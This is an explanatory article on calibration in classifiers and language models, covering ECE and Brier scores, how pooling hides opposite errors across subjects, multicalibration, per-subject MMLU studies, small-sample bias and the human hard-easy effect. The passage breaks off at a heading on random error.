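# Calibration within topics, difficulty levels and subgroups

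## What calibration is and how a good average can hide errors

Calibration is the agreement between a forecaster's confidence in their predictions and how often those predictions come true. A weather service is calibrated if rain falls on about 70% of the days to which it gave a 70% chance of rain. Machine learning researchers took the idea from the forecasting literature and apply it to classifiers and language models, so a calibrated model should be right on about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. A model can be calibrated on a large mixed set of questions but miscalibrated on each kind of question in the set, when overconfidence on one kind (average confidence above average accuracy) offsets underconfidence on another.

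### Measuring calibration

Confidence here means the probability a model gives that its own answer is correct. A researcher can read it from the model's output probabilities, taking the probability of the top-ranked answer, or can ask the model to state a percentage in words. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, defined perfect calibration by the condition

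$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

If a model is well calibrated, 80 of every 100 answers it gives at 80% confidence should be correct. Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of their day were not well calibrated. A 110-layer network was more accurate than an old 5-layer one, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. The old network's average confidence nearly matched its accuracy. Large networks are not always overconfident, however. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported that some newer families of image classifiers were both highly accurate and well calibrated. Both findings are averages over whole test sets.

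Confidence varies continuously, so a finite test set rarely has many answers with exactly the same confidence, and nobody can check the condition at every p. The usual solution is to sort the answers into bins (60–70%, 70–80% and so on) and compare average confidence with accuracy in each. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) traces it to work by Murphy and Winkler in 1977. Perfect calibration puts the points on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. The plot doesn't show how many answers each bin contains, so a large dip may come from only a few answers.

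Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the same comparison into one number and takes the bin sizes into account. With n answers in all and n_b of them in bin b,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

An ECE of 0.05 means that confidence and accuracy differ by five percentage points on average, with large bins counting for more.

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and an answer at 70% confidence scores 0.09 if it is right and 0.49 if it is wrong. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard decomposition of the score into the mean squared calibration error and the variance that remains in the outcomes among answers with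 the same confidence. This variance is small when a model gives high confidence to answers that are nearly all right and low confidence to answers that are nearly all wrong. Because the score depends on both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, a model can have a better Brier score than another model and still be worse calibrated.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a case where ECE and the Brier score rank two confidence signals differently. On 842 questions, about 28% of them answered correctly, confidence stated in words had a lower ECE than a score based on consensus in the model's answers (0.037 against 0.070), but a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). The stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the base rate. In nine of the ten experimental conditions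 it never rose above 50%, even after recalibration. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day also gets a good ECE, but those forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

### Two subjects, one confidence

Suppose a model answers 500 history questions and 500 mathematics questions, and gives 70% confidence every time. It gets 450 of the history questions and 250 of the mathematics questions right.

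| Questions | Number | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 500 | 70% | 90% | 20 points | 0.13 |
| Mathematics | 500 | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 0.29 |
| All | 1,000 | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 |

All the answers fall into one bin, where average confidence equals accuracy, so the reliability diagram has a single point, on the diagonal. Yet the model is underconfident by 20 points on the history questions and overconfident by 20 points on the mathematics questions.

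The pooled Brier score does not show the problem either. A model answering 1,000 questions that each had a true 70% chance of success would also score 0.21. The loss is visible only in comparison with a better model. One that gave 90% confidence on history and 50% on mathematics would score 0.17, with the same pooled ECE of zero.

Post-hoc recalibration adjusts confidence scores after training, using a function fitted on labelled examples. It cannot fix this model if the function's only input is the confidence score, because any such function maps 70% to a single new value. Raising 70% to 90% would correct the model's confidence in history but double its calibration error in mathematics. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) attributes this problem to an assumption in the usual diagnostics, which treat all inputs with the same confidence as interchangeable.

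The perfect pooled score also depends on the even split between the subjects. If mathematics makes up 80% of the questions, the same model's accuracy is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%, while its confidence is still 70%, so it is overconfident by 12 points. With 80% history, accuracy is 82% and the model is underconfident by 12 points. In general, if m is the share of mathematics, confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.4m − 0.2, which is zero only at m = 0.5. *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners* (2026) remarks more generally that calibration is relative to a distribution of data, and that restricting attention to one part of the data can change how often a given prediction comes true. A model with the right confidence within each subject stays calibrated under any mix of the two, as long as the questions within each subject remain of the same kind.

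### Why pooling can only lower the measured error

The example is extreme, but the direction of the effect is general. Divide a dataset into groups so that every answer belongs to exactly one, and use the same bins for all of them. For group g and bin b, let D_gb be the sum of (outcome − confidence) over the group's answers in that bin, and let n_g be the size of the group. Then

$$n \cdot \text{ECE}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_b \Bigl|\sum_g D_{gb}\Bigr| \;\le\; \sum_b \sum_g |D_{gb}|$$

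$$= \sum_g n_g \cdot \text{ECE}_g .$$

Dividing by n shows that the pooled ECE cannot exceed the average of the group ECEs, weighted by group size. The proof uses only the triangle inequality, by which the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. The two sides are equal exactly when no bin contains groups with errors of opposite sign. In the two-subject example, history contributes +100 and mathematics −100, so the left side is 0 and the right side is 200, or 20 points per question. If 80% of the questions are mathematics, the contributions are +40 and −160, so the pooled error rises to 12 points while the weighted average of the group errors is still 20.

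*Fair Spatial Indexing* (2023) uses the same argument for groups defined by location. Errors can also cancel between confidence levels, without any groups. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that putting answers of different confidence into one bin never raises the ECE, and leaves it unchanged when the errors being combined don't have opposite signs. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives a simple example in which a predictor randomly assigns a probability of 25% or 75% to the toss of a fair coin. Every prediction is off by 25 percentage points, but an ECE computed with one wide bin is zero because the errors cancel.

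The inequality applies only to the weighted average, so a single group may well have a lower ECE than the pool. It also requires shared bins, because errors could cancel out within a group's own coarser bins. ECE also tends to be too high in small samples, so some of the gap between the group and pooled figures can be noise.

This kind of cancellation occurs in practice. In *Chinese Decision*, Yan and Guo (2026) tested a family of Chinese language models that choose among listed options, using about 305,000 questions from four domains. They recalibrated each model by temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by one constant before converting them into probabilities. A constant above 1 makes every confidence less extreme. For the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, the constant was 1.108, and it changed ECE as follows.

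| Domain | Share of questions | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 31.8% | 3.03% | 1.69% |
| Medical | 65.6% | 0.17% | 1.13% |
| Legal | 1.4% | 5.70% | 4.03% |
| Finance | 1.2% | 1.50% | 3.06% |
| Pooled | 100% | 1.07% | 0.28% |

Before the correction, the model was overconfident by 3.0 points on general questions and about right, on average, on medical ones. Afterwards, it was still overconfident by 1.4 points on general questions but underconfident by 1.1 points on medical questions and 2.0 on financial ones. These opposite errors fell in the same bins, so they cancelled in the pooled figure. Pooled ECE fell by almost three quarters, while the average ECE within domains, weighted by domain size, rose slightly, from about 1.17% to 1.37%. The errors are small in absolute terms, and the same procedure lowered ECE in all four domains for the 2-billion-parameter model. But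 judged by pooled ECE alone, the smallest model would have seemed the greatest success of the three. Yan and Guo recommend a separate constant for each domain wherever the system knows a question's domain.

### Guarantees stronger than an average

Separate constants work for four domains that do not overlap. Researchers have also defined guarantees for larger collections of groups, where a group is any subset of cases that one can recognise from the input. Groups may overlap, so that one question can count as a mathematics question, a hard question and a question in Swahili. From the loosest to the strictest, the main guarantees are:

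- Aggregate calibration holds if, among all cases with a given confidence, the share of correct answers equals that confidence.
- Multiaccuracy holds if average confidence equals average accuracy in every group of a chosen collection.
- Multicalibration holds if, within every group of a chosen collection, the share of correct answers equals the confidence at every confidence level.
- Individual calibration holds if the confidence for each single input equals the true probability of success on that input, which in general nobody can learn without observing every possible input.

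Neither aggregate calibration nor multiaccuracy implies the other. The model with 70% confidence on everything is calibrated in aggregate but fails multiaccuracy in both subjects. A model can also be multiaccurate without being calibrated in aggregate. Suppose a model is right on 90% of history questions and gives half of them 100% confidence and the other half 80%, though it is equally accurate on both halves. In mathematics it is right 50% of the time and gives 60% or 40% confidence in the same arbitrary way. Its average confidence matches its accuracy in both subjects, so it is multiaccurate, but every confidence it reports is off by 10 points. *Moment Multicalibration for Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) makes the general point that a predictor can be correct on average over a set and still be biased in each prediction it makes there.

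In *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) treat the combination of multiaccuracy and aggregate calibration as a separate tier below multicalibration. Achieving this combination takes about as much data and computation as multiaccuracy alone, and much less than multicalibration. Multicalibration implies both multiaccuracy and aggregate calibration if the whole population is one of the groups.

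*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017), which introduced multicalibration, explains why calibration should be required for a chosen collection of subgroups. Calibration within one broad group is too weak. A lender that assigns every member of a community the community's average repayment rate is perfectly calibrated for that community, but members who would certainly repay still lose their loans. Protecting every conceivable subgroup would require essentially perfect predictions, which can't be learned from a small sample of labelled cases.

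### Who bears the hidden error

The pooled figure applies to a user whose questions follow the same mix as the test set. Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, point out that a person tends to ask about one subject at a time, such as abstract algebra or virology, and seldom about a broad mix. For a mathematics student using the model in the example, half of the "70%" answers are wrong. A history student may discard "70%" answers that are right nine times in ten. Detommaso and colleagues similarly describe a language model with perfect aggregate calibration that is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about the capitals of American states.

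Fixed confidence thresholds turn the hidden error into wrong decisions. A system might accept the model's answer above a certain confidence and otherwise pass the question to a person. In the two-subject example, no threshold separates the subjects. A threshold of 65% accepts everything, including mathematics answers no better than a coin toss, and a threshold of 75% passes on everything, including history answers that needed no check. Li and colleagues measured the consequences on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. They used pooled data to choose the threshold at which Google's PaLM2-Large model should be right on 90% of the accepted answers, then applied it to random mixtures of subjects from the test. The model reached 90% in only 64% of the mixtures.

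Systems that route questions between language models depend on such thresholds. *UCCI* (2026) describes a cascade, which passes a query to a more expensive model when the estimated probability of error is too high. Its estimates have an ECE of 0.03 on the workload tested. By the inequality above, the errors on different kinds of query could still be larger and opposite in sign. *RouteNLP* (2026) partly addresses this problem by setting a separate threshold for each task and each model in the cascade, using 500 labelled examples for each threshold. *RouteNLP* cautions that its 5% limit on accepted bad answers holds on average over queries, not for each query.

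Abstention can also widen gaps in accuracy between groups of people or cases. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) let classifiers withhold their least confident predictions on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. Average accuracy rose on all five. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, withholding half of the predictions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst, which widened the gap between them from 12 points to 20. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the confidence threshold rose. Jones and colleagues measured accuracy, not calibration, but they traced the disparities to a closely related problem. The worst groups contained disproportionately many confident wrong answers, so more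 errors passed the same threshold in those groups.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that when a rule withholds uncertain predictions, the uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, so people in those groups more often have their cases decided by a human without the model's prediction. Jones and colleagues got better results from models trained to reach similar accuracy in every group before any abstention. Withholding these models' uncertain predictions improved accuracy in all groups, but the training required a group label for every example.

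## Calibration across the 57 subjects of a knowledge test

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has about 14,000 questions across 57 subjects. In 2022 and 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their large models were well calibrated on it, but both companies pooled the subjects. Researchers who later measured each subject separately found larger calibration errors. Some of the increase is real, but some would appear even for a perfectly calibrated model because many subjects have only 100 to 200 questions.

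### The early reports

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four of Anthropic's models, with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. They showed each question with lettered options and read the model's confidence from the probability it gave to each letter. The largest models had calibration curves close to the diagonal on MMLU, a hard logic test and a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and it also improved when the prompt contained a few solved examples. For MMLU, Kadavath and colleagues drew these examples at random from all subjects.

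The result depended on the question format. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described GPT-4 as "highly calibrated" on a subset of MMLU after pre-training, which teaches a model to predict the next piece of text. GPT-4 was significantly worse calibrated on the same questions after post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues had also found worse calibration in models trained on human feedback, but temperature scaling with a constant of 2.5 largely corrected it on three tests.

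*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) supports this distinction. It measured confidence in the meaning of an answer instead of its exact wording, and found good calibration even in pre-trained models with under a billion parameters. It also compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The version trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers was significantly miscalibrated. The pre-trained version and the version trained only to imitate example answers were better calibrated, which the paper attributes to training objectives that reward accurate probabilities.

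Calibration can be good in one domain and poor in another. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained a classifier to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly. After training on trivia, the classifier was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. On arithmetic, story completion and writing Python functions, it was often poorly calibrated, mostly because it was underconfident. Adding these tasks to the training data lowered the Brier score from 0.194 to 0.042 on arithmetic and from 0.164 to 0.109 on Python functions. On school mathematics problems, which were in neither training set, the classifier went from underconfident to overconfident with the extra data.

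### Measuring one subject at a time

Li and colleagues cited both early reports and asked whether the pooled result held within subjects. Their opening example combines five MMLU subjects. The pooled ECE is 0.02 and the reliability diagram is nearly diagonal, but the ECE is higher in each subject alone. It is highest in virology, at about 0.07, which is 250% above the pooled figure.

Li and colleagues then calculated the ECE of LLaMA-65B, an open-weight model from Meta, in each of the 57 subjects and plotted the results as a histogram. Most subjects had a higher ECE than the whole test. They explain that overconfidence in some subjects cancels out underconfidence in others when the subjects are pooled. Since pooling can only lower the measured error, the direction of this result was close to certain in advance, though the size of the gap was not.

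### Recalibrating from twenty questions

Correcting each subject separately would require labelled data from every subject and a way to tell which subject a user is asking about. To avoid both requirements at the time of use, Li and colleagues trained a second model, the recalibrator, which takes 20 of the user's questions without their answers and predicts how far to trust the main model on similar questions.

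The recalibrator outputs a precision curve, f, which gives the share of correct answers among all answers above each confidence threshold. If f(0.5) = 0.8, 80% of the answers given with more than 50% confidence are correct. Li and colleagues preferred this to a calibration curve because it requires no bins, and some choices of bins can hide miscalibration.

Training required labelled questions sorted by subject. Li and colleagues used them to build 20,000 artificial mixtures, which they call slices:

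1. Draw a random number of subjects, about five on average, and choose that many from the 57.
2. Give the chosen subjects random weights, such as 80% biology and 20% history.
3. Sample questions in these proportions, let the main model answer them, and use the labels to calculate the slice's true precision curve.
4. Pair this curve with 20 questions from the slice, without their answers.

They fine-tuned a small language model, LLaMA-7B, on the pairs to predict precision at ten thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0, with linear interpolation between thresholds. The training objective penalised overestimates five times as heavily as underestimates, because overestimating precision is usually the worse mistake.

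A system can use the predicted curve directly, by finding the lowest threshold that reaches a target such as 90% precision. It can also convert the curve into corrected confidence scores. If N(a) is the number of answers with confidence above a, the accuracy between two thresholds a and b is

$$\frac{f(a)\,N(a) - f(b)\,N(b)}{N(a) - N(b)}.$$

Suppose 100 answers have confidence above 0.7 and 85% of them are right, while 60 of those answers have confidence above 0.8 and 95% of them, or 57, are right. Then 85 − 57 = 28 of the 40 answers with confidence between 0.7 and 0.8 are right, so the corrected confidence for that range is 70%.

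Li and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 new slices. In the table, the figures for the target and the share of correct answers kept are for PaLM2-Large with a 90% precision target. ECE is averaged over slices.

| Method | Slices meeting target | Correct answers kept | ECE, PaLM2-Large | ECE, LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | – | – | 0.063 | 0.109 |
| One temperature for all subjects | – | – | 0.063 | 0.099 |
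| Pooled curve | 64% | 88% | 0.082 | 0.103 |
| Average of the subject curves | 78% | 84% | 0.085 | 0.107 |
| Curve from 20 labelled questions | 47% | 86% | 0.078 | 0.122 |
| Recalibrator | 85% | 80% | 0.053 | 0.074 |
| True curve of the slice | 100% | 85% | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The recalibrator met the target much more often than the pooled curve but kept fewer correct answers. Much of its advantage came from making cautious estimates. When Li and colleagues trained it with equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, its success rate fell to 68%, only four points above the pooled curve. A high success rate can also be misleading. With a 95% target on LLaMA-65B, the average of the subject curves succeeded on 99% of slices, but it did so by setting the threshold so high that it kept only 2% of the correct answers.

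A low success rate is also hard to interpret, because even if a model were equally well calibrated in every subject, a threshold with exactly 90% precision on the pooled data would by chance have less than 90% precision on about half of all finite slices. The 64% therefore doesn't measure how much the subjects differ. A fairer test gives a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and 0.4 for a withheld one. The average penalty per question for PaLM2-Large was 0.169 with the pooled curve, 0.157 with the recalibrator and 0.150 with the true curve, so the recalibrator closed more than half of the gap between the pooled and true curves.

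The ECE columns show more clearly that applying one correction to all subjects can worsen calibration. Recalibrating PaLM2-Large with the pooled curve raised its average slice error from 0.063 to 0.082. The conversion from curve to confidence scores probably did not cause this, since using each slice's own true curve reduced the error to 0.009. LLaMA-30B's error also rose, from 0.093 to 0.106. But the pooled curve helped LLaMA-65B slightly, and it reduced PaLM2-Large's error from 0.059 to 0.049 on XNLI, a sentence-comparison test in ten genres and 15 languages. Pooled recalibration removes any error that all the slices share but worsens slices with the opposite error, so its net effect depends on the model and the test.

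The recalibrator had the lowest ECE of all the practical methods in each of these comparisons. Li and colleagues report a 16% improvement for PaLM2-Large, measured from its unadjusted ECE of 0.063. The reduction is 35% when measured from the pooled curve's ECE. But on 38% of the slices, PaLM2-Large had a lower ECE without adjustment than with the recalibrator.

All the MMLU slices were new mixtures of the same 57 subjects, so this part of the experiment doesn't show how well the recalibrator would work on an unfamiliar subject. Li and colleagues tested that only on XNLI, where they held ten combinations of genre and language out of training. There the recalibrator met the 90% target on 74% of slices, compared with 63% for the pooled curve. They also restricted the method to multiple-choice questions and left instruction-tuned models, the kind most people use, to future work.

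### How much of the difference is noise

ECE tends to be too high in small samples because it takes the absolute value of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin. Chance makes accuracy too high in some bins and too low in others, and the absolute values add up instead of cancelling. The size of the effect follows from the expected error of a proportion.

Take a perfectly calibrated model and a bin with m answers, each with probability p of being correct. The observed accuracy has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1−p)/m). Its distribution is roughly normal, and the average absolute deviation of a normal variable is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. The expected gap in the bin is therefore

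$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy} - p\bigr| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}.$$

With 100 questions spread evenly over ten bins, m is 10. If accuracy is about 75% in each bin, the standard deviation is 0.137 and the expected gap is 0.11. ECE is the average of the gaps, so its expected value is also about 0.11, although the true calibration error is zero. With 14,000 questions, m is 1,400 and the expected ECE is 0.009. Under these assumptions, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of about 1.1/√n on n questions.

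In a histogram of 57 small samples, most subjects will therefore show a larger calibration error than the pooled figure, even if the model is equally well calibrated in every subject. MMLU averages about 250 questions per subject, for which the formula gives an expected noise of 0.07, the same as the error for virology in the five-subject example. The comparison is rough, because fewer bins or more extreme confidences would lower the expected noise. Li and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the small MMLU samples can make the curves jagged, and point to XNLI for confirmation on larger samples.

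Noise also differs between subjects of equal size. With ten answers per bin, the expected gap is about 0.12 where the model is right half the time and 0.06 where it is right 95% of the time. A difficult subject therefore tends to have a higher ECE than an easy one even when the model is perfectly calibrated in both.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the bias by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They gave a perfectly calibrated artificial model the confidence scores of a real image classifier, drew samples of 200 predictions a million times, and found that ECE with 15 bins was systematically large. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. In large samples, ECE can also be too low, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within wide bins.

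Statisticians have proposed several corrections. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, estimate the part of the ECE that is due to chance and subtract it. They call the method heuristic, but in their experiments it came much closer to the true calibration error than plain ECE did, especially with many bins or few examples. They estimate the chance component by drawing repeated random samples, while *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) calculates it faster by integrating over the normal distribution used above. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the corrected value can be slightly negative in a finite sample, and a statistical test based on uncorrected ECE rejects well-calibrated models too often.

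Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of answers. They also propose increasing the number of bins as long as accuracy rises with confidence from one bin to the next. In their simulations, this method worked best for miscalibrated models, and subtracting the bias worked best for well-calibrated ones. *V-ECE* (2026) fits a correction to the confidence scores on one part of the data and measures how much it improves the scores on another part. A poorly fitted correction can only lower this estimate of miscalibration, so noise in the fit does not make a model look miscalibrated.

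Li and colleagues applied none of these corrections to the 57 subjects, so it is unclear from their histogram how many of the differences are real. A simpler check would be the signed difference between average confidence and accuracy in each subject, which has no upward bias. For 100 questions at 75% accuracy, its standard error is about 4 points. A subject would need a gap of about 9 points to stand out from sampling error, and chance alone would produce gaps that large in two or three of the 57 subjects.

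Comparing methods on the same slices gives better evidence, because sampling noise affects them all similarly. For PaLM2-Large, replacing the pooled curve with a curve predicted from 20 unlabelled questions reduced ECE from 0.082 to 0.053, so the questions must have carried information about how reliable the main model's confidence was. The size of the gain is less certain. Li and colleagues kept the 20 displayed questions out of training, but if other questions in the test slices also appeared in training slices, the recalibrator could have learned chance features of those questions as well as real differences between subjects. On XNLI, which has larger samples, its advantage over the pooled curve was only 0.004.

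Calibration can also differ between fields in samples large enough to make noise unimportant. Yan and Guo's smallest model had an ECE of 5.7% in law, far above its ECE in medicine. They had about 4,300 legal questions, so with ten bins chance would account for at most about two points of the 5.7%.

### Newer models, field by field

The ranking of fields by calibration varies across studies of newer models. Calibration errors are repeatedly large in multi-step logic, and calibration is often poor in law. In mathematics and medicine, the results depend heavily on the model and the questions.

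Mathematics has some of the best and some of the worst calibration results. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested fifteen models on mathematics, spatial reasoning, word lookup and questions whose answers nobody could know. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on mathematics. One exception was Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which did worse in every category than a guesser who states 25% confidence and is right 25% of the time. It was severely overconfident on the spatial and word-lookup questions but slightly underconfident on the unknowable ones.

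*Beyond Calibration* (2026) found OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 "notably miscalibrated" on both mathematics and logic, and less so on trivia. The models gave their confidence before and after working on each problem. On logic, GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.48 before solving. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ECE rose from 0.34 before solving to 0.47 afterwards, and its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Writing out a long chain of reasoning seems to have made the model more certain but not more reliable.

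The error is even larger on research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a model to resolve 87 open problems. Its average stated probability of success was 62%, but it resolved only 9 (10%). The ECE was 0.51, while chance could produce an ECE of around 0.1 with 87 problems. Almost all of the error was overconfidence, since average confidence exceeded the success rate by 0.51 as well. The stated probabilities were still somewhat informative, because a problem the model resolved had a 71% chance of having received a higher probability than one it failed to resolve.

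Question difficulty probably explains much of the difference between these results. It may not explain all of it, since Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and ECE across the tasks of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models.

The evidence on law comes mainly from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. *I-CALM* (2026) measured the calibration of GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, by subject, using five prompt wordings. Most subjects had similar calibration, but law and engineering had notably higher ECE and Brier scores. The wording made little difference. *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers* (2025) tested how well uncertainty predicts errors in four open-weight models on biology, economics, philosophy, physics, mathematics and law. Uncertainty predicted errors best in biology for all four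 models. It predicted them worst in law for three models and worst in physics for the fourth, from Mistral. For Microsoft's Phi-4, uncertainty was no better than chance at identifying wrong answers in law.

Calibration on medical questions depends heavily on the model. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam. GPT-4's answers with an average confidence of 96% were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with similar confidence were right 55% of the time. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reported an ECE of 26.6% for the chat model DeepSeek-V2-Lite on questions from medical entrance exams. A single temperature fitted on labelled questions reduced it to 1.8%.

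Results in the social sciences are similar. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) fine-tuned three models to judge research in several fields. Averaged over the models, management had the highest ECE, at 0.200, and communication the lowest, at 0.097. But the high average for management came largely from one small model, with an ECE of 0.358, so ranking the fields by these averages would mostly reflect the worst-calibrated model. Another model had an ECE of 0.096 on management, close to its own average over all fields.

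The largest comparison across models, *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which is related to calibration but different from it. Cacioli asked 33 models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 on 1,500 MMLU questions, 250 from each of six groups of subjects. A model's score is the probability that a random correct answer received higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 means that confidence does not separate the two at all. A model can score well and still be badly calibrated, for example if it is 30 points too confident on every question.

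On average, confidence separated right from wrong answers best in the applied and professional subjects, which include law, medicine and accounting (0.750), and worst in natural science (0.662) and formal reasoning (0.655). The applied subjects also had the lowest accuracy, so difficulty alone does not explain the order. The applied group did well even though it includes law, which had poor results on MMLU-Pro. However, the studies used different questions, models and measures of confidence, and Cacioli found that subjects in the same group were no more alike than subjects in different groups.

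The order was only weakly consistent across models, and mostly at its two ends. Profiles of single models were not reliable. When Cacioli split each model's questions into random halves, the six scores from one half had a median correlation of only 0.16 with those from the other. Strong models make few mistakes on MMLU, so the typical score for one model in one group rests on only 20 wrong answers. But some contrasts were too large to be noise. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro's score was 0.889 in the applied subjects and 0.485, about chance, in natural science, a difference that its overall score of 0.712 did not show.

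Errors in data processing can also create a false profile. In the first version of the atlas, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B scored 0.530, which suggested that its confidence was nearly uninformative. But Cacioli's software had inserted a default confidence of 50 for 980 of the model's 1,500 answers. The score for the remaining answers was 0.800.

The agreement may be weak partly because a subject groups together questions with different kinds of error. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found models overconfident on the logical reasoning questions of the American law school admission test but underconfident on simple science questions and on the English section of the SAT. This difference may be due as much to the type of task as to the field. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) found both overconfidence and underconfidence within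 a single topic, and used features of the model's written reasoning to tell them apart. A correction based only on those features, not the topic, improved both average and worst-topic calibration on all four datasets, compared with recalibrating all answers together.

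## The hard-easy effect in people and the dispute over its cause

Psychologists found in the 1970s that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones. For more than twenty years they disagreed about whether this pattern, called the hard-easy effect, reflects a fault in human judgment or the way researchers choose and sort questions. The dispute also matters for language models, because anyone who compares a model's calibration on hard and easy questions can make the same mistakes.

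### The original evidence

The usual reference for the hard-easy effect is a 1977 paper by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?* Participants chose between two answers and then gave the probability that their choice was correct, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. In one task they judged whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. They were right 53% of the time, but their average confidence was 68%. Overconfidence shrank on easier material and turned into underconfidence once accuracy passed about 80%.

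In that study, a question counted as easy if many participants had answered it correctly. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, acknowledged that this method artificially inflates the effect, and they ran a new experiment that fixed difficulty in advance. Each of the 500 questions was a comparison of two numbers, such as the populations of Las Vegas and Miami, the distances of two cities from a third, or the dates of two events. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff assumed that questions are harder when the two numbers are closer together, so they labelled the 250 questions with the largest ratios between the numbers easy and the rest hard. Participants got 81% of the easy questions right and 58% of the hard ones.

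The participants were twelve untrained people, fifteen whom the researchers had trained with feedback on their calibration some months earlier, and eight experts on probability judgment, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves. For each person they calculated a sensitivity ratio:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{confidence}_{\text{easy}} - \text{confidence}_{\text{hard}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{easy}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{hard}}}.$$

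A ratio of 1 means that confidence moves as much as accuracy, and a ratio of 0 means that it doesn't move at all.

| Group | Accuracy | Overconfidence | Sensitivity | Accuracy with no over- or underconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68% | +5.7 points | 0.37 | 78% |
| Trained | 67% | −2.9 points | 0.30 | 63% |
| Experts | 75% | −6.8 points | 0.60 | 58% |

Every participant had a ratio below 1. The experts knew that people are usually overconfident, and they overcorrected. They were more sensitive to difficulty than the other groups, but their confidence changed only 60% as much as their accuracy. The trained group had the best calibration score, which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff thought might be luck. The last column gives the estimated accuracy at which each group would be neither over- nor underconfident, and the trained group's accuracy on this test happened to be close to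 that level. A harder or easier test could have produced a different ranking.

### A failure to adjust for difficulty

The simplest explanation is that people really are, in the words of *Categorical Confidence* (Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein, 1983), "inadequately sensitive to the extent of their own knowledge". The paper noted that few procedures had reduced overconfidence, and that the successful ones may not have improved people's sense of how much they know. The experts' results fit this view, since knowing about overconfidence had made them less confident in general but had not made their confidence fully responsive to difficulty.

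Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggested from introspection that the hard-easy effect arises because difficulty doesn't seem to be separate information that people can add to their feeling of uncertainty, since an easy question is just one where they feel sure. The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky proposed another mechanism in 1992, in which people respond to how strongly the evidence points one way and pay too little attention to how reliable it is.

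### Random error

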